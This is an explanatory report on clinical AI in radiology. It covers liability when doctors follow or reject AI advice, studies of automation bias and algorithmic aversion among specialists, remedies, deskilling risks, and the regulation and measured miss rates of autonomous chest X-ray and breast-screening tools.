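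*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

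Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to doctors who followed the AI's advice to use the standard dose, and 4.74 to those who rejected it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, doctors who followed the advice averaged 5.16 and those who rejected it 5.03, which is not a meaningful difference. Doctors who gave the nonstandard dose were therefore rated higher when the AI had recommended it than when it had advised the standard dose. German physicians, who resemble the experts a German court would appoint, also gave lower ratings to doctors who rejected advice to use the standard dose (5.31) than to those who followed it (6.03).

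An oncologist who rejects AI advice and departs from standard care thus seems to face the greatest legal risk. But all the average ratings were above the middle of the scale, and nobody knows how a difference of half a point would change a verdict. The researchers also excluded about 44% of the lay participants because they had failed attention checks or not finished the survey.

### Whether the supervisor is a fair target

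Critics of the colleges' position worry that supervision can be nominal. A radiologist with hundreds of X-rays to sign could take the blame when a tool fails, even though the hospital bought it and the company updated it. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, who welcomed the National Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink". She agreed with the Commission that clinicians should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, and argued that responsibility should lie with those best able to control the risk. MDDUS's *AI in the NHS must support doctors* likewise objects to AI transferring new risks to doctors. Both organisations defend doctors against claims, so they have an interest in moving liability elsewhere, but that does not make their argument wrong.

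Doctors are divided. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

Defenders of clinician responsibility reply that only a clinician can judge whether an output is right for a particular patient. Suppose planning software proposes a dose that would be safe for most people, but the patient had radiotherapy to the same part of her spine six years ago. Her oncologist can find this in her notes and reject the plan. The manufacturer does not know her history and the hospital's managers do not read her notes, so if the oncologist were not responsible for checking the plan, nobody would be.

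This is a convincing reason to hold the oncologist responsible for that check, but not for everything the software does. If last week's update made the tool less sensitive, for example, only the company or the hospital could have found out. The General Medical Council's approach fits this division because it holds people responsible for the part of the work they did. It also fits the college's view that whoever approves an AI-drawn contour is responsible for its clinical use, as long as that person had a real chance to correct it.

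### Time, training and information

A supervisor has a chance of catching a wrong output only if they know what the tool can do. Ahpra expects practitioners at least to read the product information, including the tool's intended use, its limitations, when not to use it, and which populations the developer trained and tested it on. The ACR wants the instructions for use to be easily accessible from the day a tool goes live. The Royal College of Radiologists wants suppliers to provide a model card, a short summary of the training data and its limitations. None of these documents gives the tool's error rate on the department's own patients, which the hospital has to measure and share with the people who sign the reports.

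The ACR says training should match the difficulty of the task, and encourages further sessions once staff have used a tool for a while and discovered its quirks. The General Medical Council tells doctors to work within the limits of their competence, so a radiologist who has not learned a tool should say so. If the hospital puts them on the rota anyway, a patient could reasonably argue that the hospital was negligent too.

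Radiologists need enough time to check AI drafts, which can be hard to obtain. In the Northwestern study, radiologists with AI drafts spent about 160 seconds documenting each X-ray. At that pace, 100 X-rays take nearly four and a half hours. If a hospital allowed only two hours, the radiologist would have 72 seconds for each, and the hospital could hardly expect them to read every image independently and correct the draft. The ACR's parameter sets no minimum time per case, so departments have to decide what is reasonable and reduce the workload when a tool needs more checking.

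The supervisor also needs the authority to reject an output or stop using a tool. If a doctor warns managers in writing that a tool is unsafe and they tell the doctor to keep using it, the doctor may still have to answer for a careless reading. But the warning would be strong evidence against the hospital, and the General Medical Council expects doctors to raise such concerns.

### Harm from leaving a good tool unused

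A patient might also sue because a radiologist missed a cancer that an available AI tool would have found. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the national deliberation to consider cases in which not using AI counts as malpractice.

The American shipping case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows how such a claim could succeed. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. A federal appeal court held the owners liable even though tugs did not generally carry such radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. English law gives doctors more protection. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did, provided that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. In the UK, 42% of radiology departments still work without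 AI for interpreting images, so a radiologist in one of them should have little trouble finding colleagues who practise the same way.

That defence would weaken if good trials showed that a tool prevented deaths and most departments adopted it, but Lunde found very few tools with such evidence. Individual radiologists rarely control what their department buys, so a claim about a tool the hospital never bought should be brought against the hospital. A radiologist who switched off a tool that colleagues used routinely would have a weaker defence.

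The patient would still have to prove that using the tool would have made a difference. Unlike most precautions that nobody took, this one can be tested afterwards by running the stored scan through a version of the software that was available at the time. Even if the software marks the cancer, the hospital can argue that the radiologist might reasonably have rejected the mark.

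## How well do specialists catch AI mistakes?

A radiologist checking an AI tool improves on its results only by catching its errors. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have cancer. The AI misses 100 of the cancers, and a radiologist reading alone would miss 150. If their errors are independent, the radiologist will also miss 15 of the AI's 100 misses, leaving 1.5% of all the cancers undetected. If the radiologist instead accepts 60 of those 100 misses, 6% will go undetected.

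Missing 6% of cancers is still better than the AI or the radiologist would do alone. But the radiologist caught 40 of the AI's 100 misses, while an independent reader would have caught 85. If the radiologist also wrongly dismisses 10% of the 900 cancers the AI finds, the total missed rises from 60 to 150, as many as the radiologist would have missed without AI.

Radiologists and AI make the same errors more often than they would if their errors were independent. In a mammogram study covered in AuntMinnie's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection*, the software missed 10.1% of the cancers. Radiologists caught 12 of those, and the software caught five that radiologists missed. That works out to about 148 cancers, about three of which both missed. If the errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one, though these numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

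### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology dates from 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes how Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

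| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the 12 misleading cases wrong. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one.

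The effect of experience depended on the direction of the error. When the supposed AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists followed it much further than their seniors. Their average bias score was 4, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that all three groups were equally susceptible when the supposed AI suggested too low a category.

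The problem may lie in receiving advice at all, from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI.

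### False alarms and false reassurance

Later experiments used real software, and they suggest that experience protects radiologists better against false alarms than against missed findings.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how false alarms from AI affect radiologists. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with commercial AI software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The three least experienced readers gave these spots the lowest suspicion rating 63.3% of the time without AI, but only 23.3% of the time with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false findings with AI, compared with nine without it. The three most experienced readers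 gave the lowest rating 63.3% of the time with or without AI.

The same software helped the beginners find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. It missed none of the aneurysms in the test, so the experiment could not test what happens when the AI overlooks one. Several readers trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss.

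Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested whether specialists catch cancers that AI misses. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then read them again with AI six weeks later. Fourteen of the mammograms showed cancers that the AI had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, or from ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) with AI, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47.

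On 14 other mammograms, where the software had wrongly flagged a healthy woman, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers think that readers can dismiss a false mark but tend to search less when no mark appears. That seems plausible, since a mark gives the radiologist something to examine. But both results would also follow if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. All of them had the AI in that round, so the design cannot separate the two explanations.

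Smaller errors can mislead experienced readers too. In an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the AI's suggestion came first, the radiologists followed the wrong suggestions in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced, but each group had only two radiologists.

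Researchers have tested written output less often. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images with cancer risk estimates from a language model. Misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a dedicated breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. Even with correct estimates, the early-stage residents chose the correct BI-RADS category in only 44% of malignant cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than a model's answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. The comparison of error rates at Northwestern is more reassuring about drafted reports, though nobody planted errors in those drafts to test whether specialists would catch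 them.

### Radiologists, AI and the two together

These experiments don't show that radiologists would do better without AI, because they concentrate on cases where the AI was wrong. *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2024) measured the overall effect. Twenty-six radiologists in Italy read 150 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, first unaided and later with the AI's marks. The researchers also simulated two forms of double reading, in which neither reader saw the other's result and a recall by either one counted as a recall.

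| Who read the mammogram | Cancers found | Healthy breasts correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.2% | 90.8% |
| AI alone | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| Radiologist shown the AI's result | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Two radiologists, independently | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| Radiologist and AI, independently | 91.8% | 83.0% |

The AI missed 16.7% of the cancers and the average radiologist missed 30.8%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 5% of the cancers, but both missed 8.2%. When the radiologists could see the AI's result, they missed 15.5%, which is nearly twice that 8.2% and only slightly less than the AI missed alone, so most of the improvement in detection that a second reader could have added was lost.

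The radiologists who saw the AI's result also helped by rejecting its false alarms. Independent reading would have led to 88 more false recalls per 1,000 healthy breasts. In a screening programme, an arbitrator would normally overturn some of those recalls, but might also dismiss some cancers. Unlike in ordinary screening, the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

AI helped the weaker readers most. Radiologists in the lower half for unaided sensitivity improved from 56.7% to 79.7%, and those in the upper half from 81.8% to 89.2%. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports a similar pattern in a study of an AI workflow for mammography, where general radiologists benefited but breast specialists showed no significant change.

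Junior doctors may gain the most from correct AI alerts and also lose the most from wrong ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes this point by comparing one study, in which AI improved the most junior readers' accuracy most, with the Dratsch experiment, in which inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead. However, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* examined 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that AI helped some and harmed others, and that years of experience, specialising in the chest and previous use of AI did not reliably predict which. This study had a much larger sample and covered many more kinds of abnormality than the experiments that found clear differences by experience. A department that wants to know how AI affects a particular radiologist probably has to measure it.

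### When radiologists dismiss a correct result

The opposite failure, often called algorithmic aversion, is to discount the AI when it is right. The Italian results show a small amount of it. The AI alone found 25 of the 30 cancers, but the weaker half of the radiologists found only about 24 with its help, so on average they must have dismissed at least one cancer it had marked.

Stronger evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI joined two radiologists in screening 54,991 Swedish women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women one radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those the AI alone had flagged. Of the women they recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist had cancer, compared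 with 22% of those flagged by the AI alone.

For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, the radiologists recalled 46 women and found about ten cancers. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, they recalled 142 women and found about five. The 22% cancer rate among women recalled after an AI-only flag is partly due to the radiologists recalling only the most convincing of the AI's cases. Even so, they found about twice as many cancers from a third as many recalls, which suggests that they required more evidence to act on the software's flags than on a colleague's. Follow-up of the other 954 women would show how many cancers the radiologists missed by not recalling them. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, say this behaviour may lead people to underestimate what AI could do for screening.

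Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms from the 1990s onwards, gave radiologists reasons to be sceptical. It produced many false alarms, and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites population-scale research in which the area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* noted that many colleagues had had bad experiences with CAD and might be prejudiced against AI as a result.

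Radiologists in the same department can accept too many of the AI's errors and also reject too many of its correct findings. The initial ScreenTrustCAD results had already raised this concern. Telling radiologists to be more suspicious would therefore reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. The colleges' paper *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* acknowledges that recent studies cast doubt on whether a human and an AI will reliably catch each other's errors.

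### Planted errors and rare ones

The AI's suggestions were wrong about a quarter to a third of the time in the experiments by Dratsch and Pesapane, and nearly half the time in Taib's. Errors are much rarer in practice. If five women in every 1,000 screened have cancer and the AI misses 10% of cancers, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will see two or three cancers that the AI missed. If the radiologist accepted 60% of the AI's misses instead of 15%, as in the opening example, they would miss about one more cancer a year.

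Laboratory tests therefore greatly overstate how many patients automation bias harms. They may also exaggerate the bias itself, since researchers choose difficult cases, participants often lack the patient's history and earlier images, and no patient is harmed if participants are careless. In two of the experiments, researchers first showed readers examples that the AI had got right, to build their trust in it.

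Other differences work in the opposite direction. A radiologist has more reason to be wary of a tool that makes an error every few minutes than of one that has been right for months. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's flags by the second year. People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, makes this point in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), where he puts the prevalence of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%. In Taib's test set, two-thirds of the mammograms showed cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that reading a set with many cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold without their noticing. Radiologists will probably search harder for a cancer that the AI has missed if they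 expect cancer on every other scan than if they expect it on one in 250.

Radiologists in practice probably see far fewer AI errors than participants in experiments do, but they may be more likely to accept each one. The net effect of these differences is unknown.

Naturally occurring AI errors help show whether the AI misled specialists or the case was hard for both. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same lung samples with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without it. Their answers changed from right without AI to wrong with it 12 times, and from wrong to right 477 times.

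The pathologists were right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, and they gave up 12 of those correct answers, or at least three in ten. The radiologists in Pesapane's study followed planted errors at a similar rate. The comparison is loose because pathologists look at tissue under a microscope, not at scans.

### Remedies

The remedy experts recommend most often is to read the images before seeing the AI's output. In a survey reported in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*, radiologists also preferred to see the AI's marks after finishing their own review. An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* supports this order. It found that radiologists using AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

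The direct evidence, however, suggests that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion helps little. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who had already given the correct answer changed it to match a wrong suggestion in 33.9% of the relevant readings, while those who saw the AI's suggestion first followed wrong ones in 36.1%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because some radiologists in the AI-first group might have chosen the wrong category anyway. Still, the result suggests that a first reading protects patients only if something stops the radiologist from abandoning it too easily. The simulated double reading in Italy achieved its high sensitivity by counting the radiologist's first answer regardless of the AI's result.

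Dratsch proposed showing radiologists the AI's confidence scores so that they would know when to be careful. But Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 out of 100 does not necessarily mean an 87% chance of cancer. A stricter approach is to withhold the AI's answer when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on physicians and other clinicians. On cases that the AI got wrong, they were right 63% of the time without AI, 53% with its answer and 62% when uncertain answers were withheld. However, false negatives increased. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an answer to mean that nothing was wrong, a mistake that Taib's readers also seem to have made.

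Manufacturers could instead lower the threshold at which the software marks an area, so that it misses fewer cancers, but radiologists would then have more false alarms to dismiss. In the Italian study, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% raised the AI's sensitivity from 76.7% to 83.3%, but the AI also wrongly flagged 59 more of every 1,000 healthy breasts. Checking extra marks also takes time. Taib's readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

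The evidence on whether explanations help specialists catch AI mistakes is mixed. When Pesapane's team added saliency maps (heatmaps), the rate at which radiologists followed wrong suggestions fell by about half, to 17.8% when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second. But the heatmap session was always the last of three, so practice may have helped. The researchers had also altered only the AI's suggested category, so the heatmap presumably still came from the original analysis, and radiologists could have noticed the mismatch. When a real tool makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation, which may be why explanations failed to undo the harm of biased predictions in the randomised experiment on clinicians described earlier. Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong answer more convincing.

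A radiology department could measure how often its radiologists miss AI errors by planting test cases, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The department would occasionally insert an old scan on which the AI is known to be wrong, see whether the radiologist notices, and withdraw the case before anyone acts on it. One case a week would give each radiologist about 50 a year. If a radiologist accepted 30 of the 50 errors, their true rate of accepting such errors would probably lie between 46% and 74%, which is precise enough to show that there is a problem. The tests would take up reading time, and whether they would also keep radiologists alert to AI errors is largely untested.

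Pesapane advises radiologists to record every disagreement with the AI, so that after a year they know where it fails on their own patients. This feedback is cheaper, but the log omits any AI miss that the radiologist accepted, so the department would still need someone to reread a sample of scans without the AI. In an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. If radiologists read the same set with the AI, the department would also learn how well they catch its mistakes.

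Training in AI may matter less than training in radiology. Among the 140 chest X-ray readers, previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit from it. The residents who resisted misleading risk estimates were those who had completed their breast imaging rotation, but they were also more advanced in other respects, so the rotation may not be the only reason.

### Keeping the ability to read without AI

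The ACR's qualified end-user must be able to interpret the images without the AI. Constant use of AI could erode that ability in experienced radiologists and prevent new ones from acquiring it. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls the failure to acquire it "never-skilling". A trainee who sees the AI's answer from the start gets fewer chances to struggle with a difficult scan, make a mistake and find out why.

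Triage software can give readers a hint even when it marks nothing on the images. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that a trainee who opens a scan from the top of an urgent list loses the chance to judge it without that hint. A department that sorts its list this way would struggle to follow the Royal College of Radiologists' rule that trainees read scans before seeing the AI's output.

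These risks are supported more by reasoning than by measurement. Showing that radiologists had lost skill would require testing them without AI before a department introduced it and again some years later, alongside a comparison group that had not used it. The Italian study gives an indirect reason for concern. Without AI, radiologists who read more than 3,000 mammograms a year found 73.7% of the cancers, while those who read fewer than 1,000 found 50.0%. If practice explains part of this gap, radiologists who rarely read without AI may come to perform more like the lower-volume group. However, the gap may instead exist because better readers do more screening.

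The remedies take time that departments bought the software to save. Wu also wants trainees to read scans before seeing the AI's results, and to discuss cases in which the algorithm was wrong. AI might also help teach them by searching thousands of a trainee's past readings for patterns of error that no supervisor could see. Qualified radiologists could keep in practice by reading some lists with the AI switched off, which would also prepare them for software failures.

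A department could check whether this works by testing its radiologists without AI once a year, but it would have to choose its own pass mark. The ACR does not say how well someone must read without AI to be considered capable of it, and the unaided radiologists in Italy found anywhere from 43.3% to 96.7% of the cancers.

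## May an AI tool report or treat without a specialist's review?

At least two products have European certification to report normal images without a radiologist's review. One is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which analyses chest X-rays. The other is Vara's breast-screening software, certified in September 2026. Certification lets a company sell its product for that purpose, but a hospital that uses it must also comply with laws on radiation, medical licensing and AI.

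### What the law allows

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats most diagnostic software as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

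These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Neither article requires a doctor to check every result. Article 14 matches the amount of oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. It requires people to confirm individual results only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A human on the loop could therefore satisfy the Act. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has taken a stricter view. According to a case study by Oxipit, Dutch medical law and the AI Act both require a physician to validate a result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. Dutch law may require this, but such a requirement is hard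 to find in the AI Act.

Radiation law may be a bigger obstacle. The EU's Euratom directive and the UK's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations both require someone to evaluate the result of each medical exposure to radiation. In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a blog post written soon after ChestLink's certification in 2022, the consultancy Hardian Health concludes that the evaluator must be a trained and qualified person. No court appears to have tested that reading. The regulations cover only ionising radiation, so they would not stop software from reporting an MRI or ultrasound scan without human review.

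The Royal College of Radiologists wrote in January 2026 that autonomous AI was not permissible in the UK, and this appears not to have changed since. The National Commission recommended authorising healthcare AI in stages, which might eventually provide a route to autonomy.

In the United States, the FDA has allowed autonomous diagnosis outside radiology. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no eye specialist has to interpret. It does not appear to have authorised any radiology product to issue a final report alone. Even if it did, the software could not hold a licence to practise medicine, which states grant only to people. The rules are stricter for mammograms, because federal regulations require a qualified physician to interpret every one.

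Companies in Australia must enter diagnostic software on a national register before they supply it. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, the device regulator, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. It puts software that makes a diagnosis itself in a higher risk class than software that helps a health professional diagnose the same disease. A company could therefore apply to sell an autonomous tool, but a doctor who relied on it without review would breach Ahpra's guidance and go against RANZCR's paper on autonomous AI.

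### How ChestLink clears a chest X-ray

ChestLink reports a chest X-ray on its own only when it finds no sign of an abnormality and its confidence in that result is high enough. It then writes a normal report and sends it to the hospital's image archive. It leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist, including many that turn out to be normal.

ChestLink is meant to clear only X-rays that any radiologist would call normal. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* says this is because radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities and know things about the patient that the software does not.

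Oxipit describes the decision only in outline, but a Danish study of another commercial tool shows how such a decision can be made. The tool gave each X-ray a separate score for each of 85 possible findings. Its manufacturer put the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 and took the highest as the score for the whole X-ray. If the threshold were 0.05, an X-ray whose highest score was 0.03 would count as normal, but one with 84 scores of 0.01 and a single score of 0.06 would go to a radiologist.

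A lower threshold for flagging an X-ray as abnormal misses fewer abnormalities but clears fewer normal X-rays. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a study of 1,961 patients. With sensitivity set at 98% or higher, the tool could clear 24.5% to 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays, depending on the threshold. A 67-year-old woman in the study had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported it and sent her for a CT. The AI missed it at the 98% setting but not at 99% or 99.9%.

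ChestLink received its European certificate in risk class IIb in March 2022. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* calls it the first approved imaging product to diagnose autonomously. EU rules put software in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Hardian Health supposes that Oxipit argued for the lower class by saying that a missed abnormality would not kill the patient, since doctors who suspect something critical should order a CT anyway. That argument is less convincing for early lung cancer, which may be visible on an X-ray before anyone has a reason to order a CT.

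Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink in three stages. The hospital first runs it on old X-rays to see how many it would clear. Staff then check its draft reports on new patients. In the third stage, it reports alone.

Oxipit expected hospitals to reach the last stage in early 2023, but it is unclear how many have done so. Oxipit says in another case study that a clinic now uses autonomous reporting for healthy chest X-rays. Leiden has tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays but has not let it report alone. Oxipit may now find it easier to reach hospitals because Sectra, a large supplier of medical imaging systems, completed its purchase of the company in April (Sectra, 2026).

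### What the studies of cleared X-rays show

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared an autonomous tool with the original radiology reports for 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. AuntMinnie identifies the tool as ChestLink. Both were judged against the readings of chest radiologists who had not seen the AI's results. ChestLink identified 99.8% of the X-rays with critical abnormalities as not clearly normal, while the original reports identified 93.5% of them.

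This comparison is biased in ChestLink's favor. The tool sent about nine in ten of the X-rays to a radiologist. The study counted each abnormal one it sent as a success, even though the radiologist might still have missed the abnormality, so a tool that sent every X-ray to a radiologist would score 100%.

For a patient whose X-ray gets no human review, the share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal matters more. ChestLink cleared 130 X-rays, ten of which were abnormal. Some of the ten may have shown only harmless changes, but one showed a critical abnormality. That puts the rate of critical abnormalities among cleared X-rays at about 0.8%, though with so few X-rays the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%.

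Two larger UK studies give more precise figures. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a 2024 conference presentation about ChestLink. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) covers a different product, Annalise CXR, which ran in the background at five NHS sites for a year.

| Study | Tool | X-rays | Cleared as normal | Important misses | Misses as a share of cleared X-rays |
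|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | ChestLink | 1,529 | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |
| UK conference study | ChestLink | 82,761 | 9,821 | 15 | 0.15% |
| Storey and colleagues | Annalise CXR | 63,083 | 12,422 | 31 | 0.25% |

The software's 31 misses amount to about one in 400 of the X-rays it cleared. This rate is five times the 0.05% that Storey and colleagues report, because they divide the misses by all 63,083 X-rays, including the 50,661 that the software did not clear and radiologists would still read.

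Both UK studies looked for misses by comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports. Neither would have counted a tumour that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked, so the true miss rates are probably higher. Storey and colleagues also propose that radiologists read the apparently normal X-rays later, which is more cautious than ChestLink's use, in which no radiologist reads them.

In the second Danish study, the AI's mistakes were, on average, more serious than the radiologists'. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's condition into account and the AI does not. He concludes that AI needs a higher sensitivity than a radiologist before it can safely report alone.

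How much work ChestLink saves depends on the patients. It could correctly clear 7.8% of all the X-rays in the first Danish study and 11.6% of those from outpatients, according to RSNA (2023). Leiden's figure was 15% to 20%. Oxipit says ChestLink can automate up to 30% of the work, which may be realistic in a clinic where most people come for routine checks. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each takes three or four minutes to read. Clearing 15% to 20% of them would save about 170 to 310 hours a year, or less if normal X-rays are quicker to read than the rest.

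### Sixty misses in 30,000 X-rays

Suppose a hospital group takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and its AI clears 30,000 of them as normal. If 0.2% of the cleared X-rays show something important, 60 patients a year will wrongly receive a normal report.

To judge whether 60 is too many, the group needs to know how many of those findings radiologists would also have missed. By definition, the AI missed every important finding on the 30,000 X-rays, so a radiologist reading them could miss at most the same 60 and would probably find some. If radiologists would have found 40, leaving the X-rays to the AI adds 40 missed findings a year.

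Published rates of human error are not enough to answer this question. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used AI to recheck 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported, and found 35 important misses, including 25 lung nodules. That is about 0.14%, close to the rates for AI in the UK studies, but it covers all X-rays, including difficult ones, while the AI's rates cover only the X-rays that were easiest for the AI. It also excludes abnormalities that both the radiologists and the AI overlooked.

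Autonomous clearing therefore cannot reduce the number of findings missed on the cleared X-rays, but it could have other benefits. At two minutes per X-ray, it would save the group's radiologists 1,000 hours. Patients would get results sooner, and some would avoid unnecessary tests. Oxipit (2022) describes a study in Oulu, Finland, in which the first readers reported 4,451 X-rays as normal and a panel later judged 4,644 normal, so the first readers had raised at least 193 false alarms. If radiologists would have raised false alarms on 1% of the 30,000 X-rays, autonomous clearing would spare about 300 patients a year from them.

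The saved time could also prevent misses on the other 70,000 X-rays. If these contain 10,000 important findings and radiologists miss 5%, they miss 500. If the extra time lets them cut this to 4.5%, they miss 450, and the 50 findings gained outweigh the 40 lost. If the hospital group instead employs fewer radiologists, nothing offsets the 40 lost. None of the studies measured what radiologists did with the time.

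### Fewer readers in breast screening

The evidence is much better for breast screening than for chest X-rays, and it includes a large randomised trial. However, the trial reduced the number of human readers rather than removing them.

The trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or reading supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read each mammogram with a lower score, and two read each of those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the scores and decided whom to recall.

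Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, because these include the cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. According to an earlier report, AI reduced reading work by 44%.

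The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not materially worse than double reading, and it did. It used one AI product in one region of Sweden with experienced readers, so the results may not apply to every screening programme.

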